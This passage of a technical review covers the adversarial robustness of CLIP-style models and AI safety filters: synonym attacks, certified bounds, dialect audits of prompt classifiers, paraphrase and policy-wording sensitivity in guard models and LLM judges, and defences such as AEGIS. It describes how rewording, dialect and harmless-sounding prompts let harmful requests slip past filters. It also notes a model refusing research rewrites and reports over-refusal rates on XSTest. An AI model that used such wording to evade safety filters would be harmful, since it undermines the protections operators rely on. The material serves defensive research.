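In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP against changes to whole words. Their method, MMCoA, fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders. One contrastive loss matches altered texts with original images, and another matches altered images with original texts. The table shows tagging accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

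| Training | CIFAR-100, original text | CIFAR-100, altered text | ImageNet, original text | ImageNet, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.3 | 37.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.2 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 17.6 |
| Altered images only | 80.0 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 15.8 |
| MMCoA | 81.5 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 41.3 |

Training on altered images again helped little with altered text. MMCoA did much better. It even beat ordinary fine-tuning with unaltered text on ImageNet, though it scored 3.7 points lower on CIFAR-100.

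However, the results are weak evidence about synonyms. Most of the substitutions replaced the category name with a word that a language model predicted would fit the sentence. Almost any noun fits after "This is a photo of a", so some replacements may name a different thing. Training a model to ignore such changes would repeat the mistake of treating "boat" and "goat" as the same. The models in this test were also trained and tested on the same dataset, so the scores don't show how they would handle new category names.

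Attacks that change both the text and the picture are harder to resist. In *SoK* (2024), combined defences reached only about 50 per cent accuracy at finding the right text for a picture when attacks altered one token and slightly changed the picture.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) points to a more basic difficulty. A search engine must still tell different inputs apart, so its developers have to specify which inputs belong together. This is the same problem as choosing the allowed set.

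### Can anyone guarantee that a rewording won't work?

A guarantee has to cover every allowed wording, including untested ones. Jia and colleagues obtained the first such guarantees for large sets of word substitutions using interval bound propagation. This method finds the smallest and largest value that each entry of a word's vector can take across the word's allowed replacements. It then calculates how much these ranges could change the output of each layer of the network.

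For example, suppose a simple classifier labels a review positive when the sum of its word scores is above zero. If replacements for one word score between 0.2 and 0.5, and those for another between −0.1 and 0.3, the sum must lie between 0.1 and 0.8, so the review stays positive under every combination. With nine choices for each word, adding the two lowest scores and the two highest scores covers all 81 texts. In a deep network, the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones, so a model may be robust even when the method can't prove it.

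Jia and colleagues also trained models to reduce the calculated upper limit on the loss. The table shows accuracy under substitutions chosen to mislead the model, both on film reviews and on a task where the model decides whether one short sentence follows from another.

| Training | Film reviews | Short sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| With random substitutions added | 35% | 71% |
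| With guaranteed limits | 75% | 75% |

Training on random substitutions protected models nearly as well as guaranteed limits did for short sentences, but much less well for long reviews, which have far more possible combinations of substitutions. Image queries are short, so training on ordinary paraphrases, as ParaCLIP does, may protect against chosen synonyms better than the results for reviews suggest. This is a guess that has not been tested on image search.

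The models in that study were small. Later methods also certify text classifiers over fixed sets of synonyms. *SAFER* (2020) uses a synonym table. *Text-CRS* (2023) gives closer synonyms a higher probability, and its guarantee extends further when the classifier strongly favours one answer. *S-GBT* (2026) still defines the allowed set as each word's nearest neighbours in a vector space. None of these guarantees covers a roundabout description, a new slang term or any other wording outside its set.

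An image search would need a guarantee that rewording won't change the order of the pictures. The margin condition given earlier guarantees this for a pair of pictures, but CLIP's margins are usually too small to meet it. For short queries, checking every allowed wording may be more practical. Yang and colleagues point out that limiting how many words can change keeps the number of texts manageable. A ten-word caption with eight synonyms per word has 2,961 versions, including the original, if at most two words can change, but about 3.5 billion if every word can.

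A developer could encode all 2,961 versions and compare their results. This would give an exact answer for that synonym table and gallery, but the developer would have to repeat the comparison whenever new pictures arrived.

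## What does this mean for safety filters?

Rewording a request can lead a text filter to block something harmless or miss something harmful. In one audit, rewriting harmless image requests in Chicano English raised the share a prompt classifier flagged from 16 to 44 per cent. A filter that checks only the picture avoids this problem, but its decisions can still depend on how its developers worded the categories.

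### Where does wording enter a filter?

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It misses any synonym that its developers didn't list, and it may block harmless prompts that contain a listed word, such as a recipe for chicken breast. A prompt classifier is a network trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. It can recognise wordings that nobody listed, but it may also respond to a style that was common in the harmful examples.

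Other prompt filters use a threshold on text vectors. LatentGuard, for instance, compares the request's vector with the vector of each harmful concept on a list and flags the request if any similarity is high enough. The result depends on the user's wording and on the developers' names for the concepts.

An image filter can use the same kind of list. If u is the picture's vector and c₁ to c_K are the text vectors of K forbidden concepts, the filter blocks the picture when

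max u · cⱼ > θ, over j = 1, …, K,

where θ is the threshold. The user's words don't appear in this formula. An uploaded photo gets the same score whatever caption comes with it. With an image generator, a different wording can produce a different picture, but the filter still judges only what the generator drew.

The developers' words do appear, because each c is the vector of a text they chose. Renaming a concept can therefore change which pictures the filter blocks, just as renaming a category can change a tag. Exceptions such as "a knife, but not in a kitchen" are also risky, since CLIP handles negation poorly. But developers choose these names once and can test them on labelled pictures, which they can't do for every wording users will think of.

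Some image filters avoid concept names by training a classifier on labelled pictures. Others give a multimodal language model the picture and a written policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes how this kind of judgement works for text. The model identifies a category, such as violence, and a level of severity, then applies the policy's rule for that combination. If an image filter's model isn't given the user's text, rewording that text can't change the result, but rewording the policy can.

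### An audit in five dialects of English

The figures for Chicano English come from *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), an audit published in August. It started with 2,216 prompts for harmful pictures and 2,400 harmless prompts based on COCO captions, all in Standard American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English, which gave 23,080 pairs of standard and dialect prompts.

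The researchers tested three text filters: NSFW-T (an open classifier built on a small language model), LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each filter missed and the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, missed | NSFW-T, wrongly flagged | LatentGuard, missed | LatentGuard, wrongly flagged | OpenAI, missed | OpenAI, wrongly flagged |
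|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 28.4 | 15.6 | 62.7 | 3.8 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| African American | 11.9 | 32.4 | 47.6 | 8.1 | 73.1 | 0.1 |
| Chicano | 23.9 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 2.8 | 71.8 | 0.2 |
| Singaporean | 25.9 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 8.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 |
| Indian | 30.6 | 15.7 | 65.4 | 1.3 | 70.2 | 0.2 |
| Jamaican | 26.8 | 8.0 | 58.3 | 6.5 | 74.6 | 0.2 |

With African American English, NSFW-T's detection of harmful prompts and its wrongful flagging of harmless ones both rose by about 16 points, much as if it used a lower threshold for speakers of that dialect. With Chicano English, wrongful flags rose by 28 points and detection by less than 5, so the classifier became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It became better at this with Jamaican English, making half as many wrongful flags as with standard English and missing slightly fewer harmful prompts.

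The problem with LatentGuard is that it flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American and Singaporean English. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but the filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts.

OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed slightly more of the harmful ones in four of the dialects. Its high miss rate in every variety may partly reflect the choice of prompts. About 36 per cent of the harmful prompts are requests for cartoon characters, logos or political subjects, which a general moderation service may not be designed to block.

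The service also missed more harmful prompts in two regional varieties of other languages. Its detection rate fell from 31.9 per cent in Standard German to 24.1 in Bavarian, and from 27.7 per cent in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2 in Egyptian Arabic. Wrongful flags hardly changed. The researchers tested only this filter in German and Arabic, because the other two work only in English.

The audit may be least informative about the most graphic requests. GPT-5.4, which is safety-trained, refused to rewrite some prompts, and the researchers kept only those it rewrote in all five dialects. They aimed for 200 prompts per category and got 200 for logos and cartoon characters, but only 80 for explicit pornography. Some categories were also small to begin with, so refusals don't account for every shortfall. The filters might respond differently to the prompts that were excluded.

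### Do the filters react to dialect or to any unusual text?

Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of errors until CLIP's text encoder placed each misspelled prompt about as far from the original as the dialect version was.

For NSFW-T, typing errors can't explain the effect. Chicano English raised wrongful flags by 28.2 points, while typing errors in the same comparison lowered them by 0.1. The results for the other filters are less clear. Jamaican English lowered the OpenAI service's detection rate by 4.6 points, and typing errors account for 2.8 of those. With LatentGuard, typing errors raised wrongful flags more than the dialect did in three of the five comparisons. The test also matches distances in CLIP's vectors, which may not be equal for a filter with a different text encoder.

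The rewriting could account for some of the effect. No native speakers checked the prompts, unlike in DialectGen, where two had to approve each pair. Kim and colleagues instead had another model translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. A language model gave the original and the back-translated version the same harm rating in 95 per cent of cases. But an automatic evaluator judged that 93 per cent of the harmless Chicano English prompts, which had the most wrongful flags, kept their meaning after back-translation, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the other harmless prompts.

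One of these prompts describes a train's lights as "all glowing and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. People use "and stuff" in many varieties of English, so the classifier may be reacting to informal language in general. That would still harm people who write this way, but they are a different and larger group than speakers of one dialect.

### Balanced training data

A small number of dialect examples in training may prevent much of the problem. Kim and colleagues trained the language model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. When trained only on standard English, the model averaged 95.0 per cent accuracy, but 68.2 per cent on the worst combination of dialect and harmfulness. When 1 per cent of the training prompts (about 40) were in dialect, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 99.5 per cent.

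With half as many dialect prompts, the worst figure was 84.6 per cent and varied greatly between training runs. Sampling the dialect examples more often during training raised it to 90.8 per cent. A more complex method that also gives extra weight to the worst group reached 91.5 per cent, a negligible gain given the variation between runs.

These accuracies are too high to expect in practice. The harmful prompts came from one benchmark, and a language model wrote the harmless ones from COCO captions, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two sources apart. A test on real requests would show whether 1 per cent is enough.

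Filters on training data could make the imbalance worse, although published tests of how rewording affects such filters are hard to find. Suppose a collection of harmless captions is 1 per cent Chicano English and 99 per cent standard English, and a developer removes every caption that NSFW-T flags. At the rates in the audit, the Chicano English share would fall to 0.67 per cent, leaving even fewer examples of the dialect to train a model on. Filtering by picture instead of caption would avoid this particular loss.

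### What happens after the prompt filter?

Kim and colleagues also generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, first without any safeguards. Two image classifiers gave pictures from dialect and standard prompts nearly the same risk scores. The average differences were below 2 points, while pictures from harmful standard prompts scored 10 on one classifier and 51 on the other. This result is compatible with DialectGen, which measured whether the picture showed what the user wanted. A generator can draw the wrong thing for a dialect word without making the picture more or less dangerous.

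They then added two safeguards that work inside the generator. PromptGuard attaches a learned safety vector to the prompt, while Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture away from harmful content as it forms. The researchers used CLIP to check whether either safeguard damaged harmless pictures by making them fit the standard prompt much less well. PromptGuard did so for 20 per cent of standard prompts and 40 to 50 per cent of dialect prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion did so for fewer than 1 per cent in every variety.

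Safe Latent Diffusion treats dialects more evenly partly because it filters out less. When both prompts in a pair produced harmful pictures without protection, one of the image classifiers still flagged 54 to 66 per cent of the pictures from dialect prompts with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 5 to 15 per cent with PromptGuard. The CLIP score is also a rough measure of damage, since a change of style or layout can lower it even when nothing is censored.

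### Paraphrases and guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested how paraphrases affect guard models, which check a chatbot's answers for harmful content. In one example, a model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

Researchers tested six open models from three families and counted an answer as unstable if at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers a model had rated clearly safe were unstable. Of those it had rated clearly unsafe, 36 to 75 per cent were unstable, depending on the model. A filter with this weakness would rarely block a safe answer because of its phrasing, but it could let many harmful ones through.

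The second range is uncertain. One of its figures, 35.71 per cent, matches 5 out of 14, so the models may have rated very few answers clearly unsafe. The measure also counts the worst of several paraphrases, not a typical one. And some of the paraphrases are doubtful, because the same small language model wrote and checked them. In a separate test against human ratings, only 64 per cent of the sentence pairs the model accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92 per cent but rejected most of the good pairs.

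Pinneri and Louizos then trained each model to give all n paraphrases of an answer similar scores. If pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is a shared target, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Using the average score as the target made the models more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores towards "safe". The researchers therefore chose a lower target when a few paraphrases had unusually high safety scores, and a higher one when a few had unusually low scores. On average across the six models, the rate of unstable answers fell from 36 to 15 per cent, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 66 to 68 per cent.

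Consistency alone doesn't make a good filter. The small version of ShieldGemma was the most stable model after this training, but it still got only 49 per cent right on the safety test. The training also had mixed results for styles it didn't include, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For three of the six models, answers rated clearly safe became less stable in these styles.

They also report that a simpler method, temperature scaling, makes guard models more consistent. It divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant. This changes how confident the scores look but keeps each one on the same side of 0.5, so it can't change any verdict at that threshold. The reported drop in changed verdicts among uncertain answers, from 50 to 3 per cent for ShieldGemma, must come from sorting the answers into different confidence groups.

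### Rewording the policy

A model that judges content against a written policy can also give different verdicts when only the policy's wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this with four small language models that judged logs of AI agents' actions. Three people checked that each rewritten policy had the same meaning as the original. Because the models sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing changes, the researchers calculated

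excess changes = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a rerun.

If rewording the policy changes 12 of 100 verdicts and rerunning it with the same wording changes 5, the excess is 7 points. The largest measured excess was 9.1 points. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four models.

When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. These figures don't support their conclusion that the models react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Half of the logs from their main source were also deliberately ambiguous cases, compared with about a tenth of the full collection, so ordinary material would probably produce fewer changes. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes.

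Other tests found larger effects. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reworded the policy for several text moderators and found that the effect varied a lot between models. On XSTest, a set of questions that tests for excessive caution, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate fell from 97 to 49 per cent, while Gemma-2-9B's rose from 34 to 35 per cent.

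*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out that overall accuracy can hide such changes. Recall can similarly hide changes in search results. A developer who edits a policy should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as overall accuracy.

All of these tests used text. A judge that checks pictures also takes the same kind of policy as input, so similar effects are likely, but their size is unknown.

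### When harmless words produce a harmful picture

Prompt filters tend to miss requests that use harmless-sounding words to evoke a prohibited image, because the text contains nothing objectionable. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that works as the model generates the image.

AEGIS uses the generator's attention heads, small units that carry information between the words and the parts of the picture. It first runs the generator on a plain description of the forbidden content, such as violence, and records each head's output as a reference vector a. A simple classifier, trained on 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts, then finds the heads whose similarity to the reference best separates the two groups. AEGIS selects about a tenth of the heads and changes their output v during generation to

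v′ = v − αω‖v‖â, where ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a)/β)).

Here â is the vector a scaled to length one, α sets the strength of the correction, and ω reduces it when v is only slightly similar to the reference. In practice, ω works almost like an on-off switch, although Huang and colleagues present it as a gradual control. They set β to 0.01, so the correction reaches full strength at a cosine similarity of only 0.01, and with α at 4.5 or 6, the correction is several times as long as the original output.

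The table shows the percentage of these misleading prompts that still produced a picture that an image classifier flagged.

| Generator | Violence, no defence | Violence, AEGIS | Nudity, no defence | Nudity, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65 | 0 | 98 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51 | 4 | 54 | 2 |
| FLUX.1 | 58 | 26 | 85 | 40 |

AEGIS was much less effective on FLUX.1, the newest of the three models. The nudity figures without a defence are also inflated, because the detector counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. These made up just over half of its detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The improvement wasn't limited to these categories, though, since detections of bare female breasts fell from 97 to 4.

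Part of AEGIS's advantage over other defences comes from its training examples, which the researchers produced with the same method as the test prompts. When they used such examples with ESD, an older method that retrains the generator, none of its pictures were flagged for either kind of content. ESD's pictures then matched ordinary prompts slightly less well than AEGIS's, so AEGIS may still have a small advantage in quality.

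The test can't show whether AEGIS is better than an image filter, because an attack counted as successful only if a classifier flagged the finished picture. Using the same classifier as a filter would therefore have blocked every successful attack. AEGIS can produce a usable picture instead of a refusal, but it adds about 0.9 seconds per picture.

### Harmless pictures that look similar

Huang and colleagues tested whether each defence would spoil pictures made from harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. For example, kitchen scenes can share colours with violent ones, and a shop mannequin can resemble a naked person. The researchers used CLIP's cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, to measure how well each picture matched its prompt.

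For prompts resembling violence, the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 33.3. SAFREE, which removes harmful directions from the text vectors, scored 30.6, and the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion scored 30.7. For prompts resembling nudity, the unprotected model scored 33.1 and CAD, which switches off selected parts of the generator, scored 30.7. AEGIS scored highest in both groups, with 34.8 for violence and 35.3 for nudity.

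This is weak evidence, because there were only five prompts for each kind of content. AEGIS also scored higher than the unprotected generator, which preserving the original picture can't explain. Most of the other evidence of over-blocking is selected pictures, and it doesn't always agree with the scores. Huang and colleagues say UCE, which edits the generator's weights, damages harmless pictures, but it scored 33.4 on the nudity look-alikes, slightly above the unprotected generator.

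A test with 1,000 ordinary COCO captions gives firmer evidence of side effects. UCE lowered the average fit between picture and caption from 30.9 to 28.2, while AEGIS lowered it only to 30.2 with its nudity settings and 30.7 with its violence settings. However, ordinary captions rarely come close to violating a policy, so this test may miss the errors that the look-alike prompts were meant to find.

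### What does a lower threshold cost?

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 violate its policy. Its filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the 9,900 harmless requests, or 99. A lower threshold would catch more violations but wrongly block 4 per cent of harmless requests, or 396. Whether the 297 additional wrongful blocks are worthwhile depends on how many more violations the filter catches. In the table, the filter is assumed to have caught 70 violations before the change.

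| Additional violations caught | Additional wrongful blocks for each one | Share of blocked requests that violate the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 16% |
| 15 | 20 | 18% |
| 30 | 10 | 20% |

Before the change, 41 per cent of blocked requests violated the policy. If the lower threshold catches 15 more violations, it is worth using only if missing a violation is at least 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless request. That may be true of child abuse images but probably not of mild swearing, so a service may need different thresholds for different categories.

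The answer also depends on how common violations are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests violated the policy, the same increase in detection, from 70 to 85 per cent, would catch 150 more of them. Wrongful blocks would rise from 90 to 360, an increase of fewer than two for each additional violation caught. A threshold that works well for reports from worried users could therefore be a poor choice for all uploads.

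An average rate of wrongful blocks can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a tenth of harmless requests come from speakers of one dialect, and the filter wrongly blocks their harmless requests 2.8 times as often as other people's, the ratio for Chicano English with NSFW-T. If the overall rate were 4 per cent, the filter would block 9.5 per cent of that group's harmless requests and 3.4 per cent of everyone else's. About 94 of the 396 wrongly blocked requests would come from the dialect speakers. Raising the threshold would reduce wrongful blocks for both groups, but it would also let more violations through.

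### When do several filters help?

A service can use several filters and block a request or picture if any of them flags it. If two filters miss violations at rates a and b, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same items. The table returns to the example of 100 violations and 9,900 harmless requests. Each filter misses 20 per cent of violations and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, with the same correlation for both kinds of error.

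| Correlation between errors | Violations that both miss | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 148 |
| 1 | 20 | 99 |

If the two filters make independent errors, adding the second cuts missed violations from 20 to 4 but doubles the wrongful blocks. If they make identical errors, adding it changes nothing. Blocking only when both filters agree would, with independent errors, raise missed violations to 36 and reduce wrongful blocks to about one.

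Filters that share a text encoder or training data are likely to make errors on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues found a possible example in PromptGuard and Safe Latent Diffusion, which both use CLIP's text vectors. When harmful prompts were in Jamaican English rather than standard English, the share of pictures that a classifier still flagged fell from 14 to 5 per cent with PromptGuard and from 66 to 54 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion. The researchers suggest that the dialect moved the shared text vectors in a way that affected both safeguards. Protection improved in this case, but a shift in the other direction could weaken both at once.

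Adding a second prompt filter may help less than adding an image filter. If a dialect word causes a prompt filter to miss a harmful request, an image filter can still block the picture. It also gives some protection against people who try many wordings, because it checks the content of each picture. An encoder trained to resist misspellings, such as one from LEAF, could strengthen the prompt filter but would do little about synonyms or dialect.

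An image filter can't correct a wrongful block by the prompt filter, because the generator never makes the picture. One solution is for the prompt filter to block only the clearest violations and pass uncertain requests to the generator and the image filter. This takes more computing, since the service generates pictures that it may discard. It also doesn't suit requests where the text itself is harmful, such as a threat against a named person.

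Developers can measure how much a second filter adds by running both on the same labelled requests, including dialect versions and paraphrases, and counting the violations each one misses. If each misses 20 of 100 violations, including 15 that both miss, the second filter catches only 5 of the 20 that the first misses.
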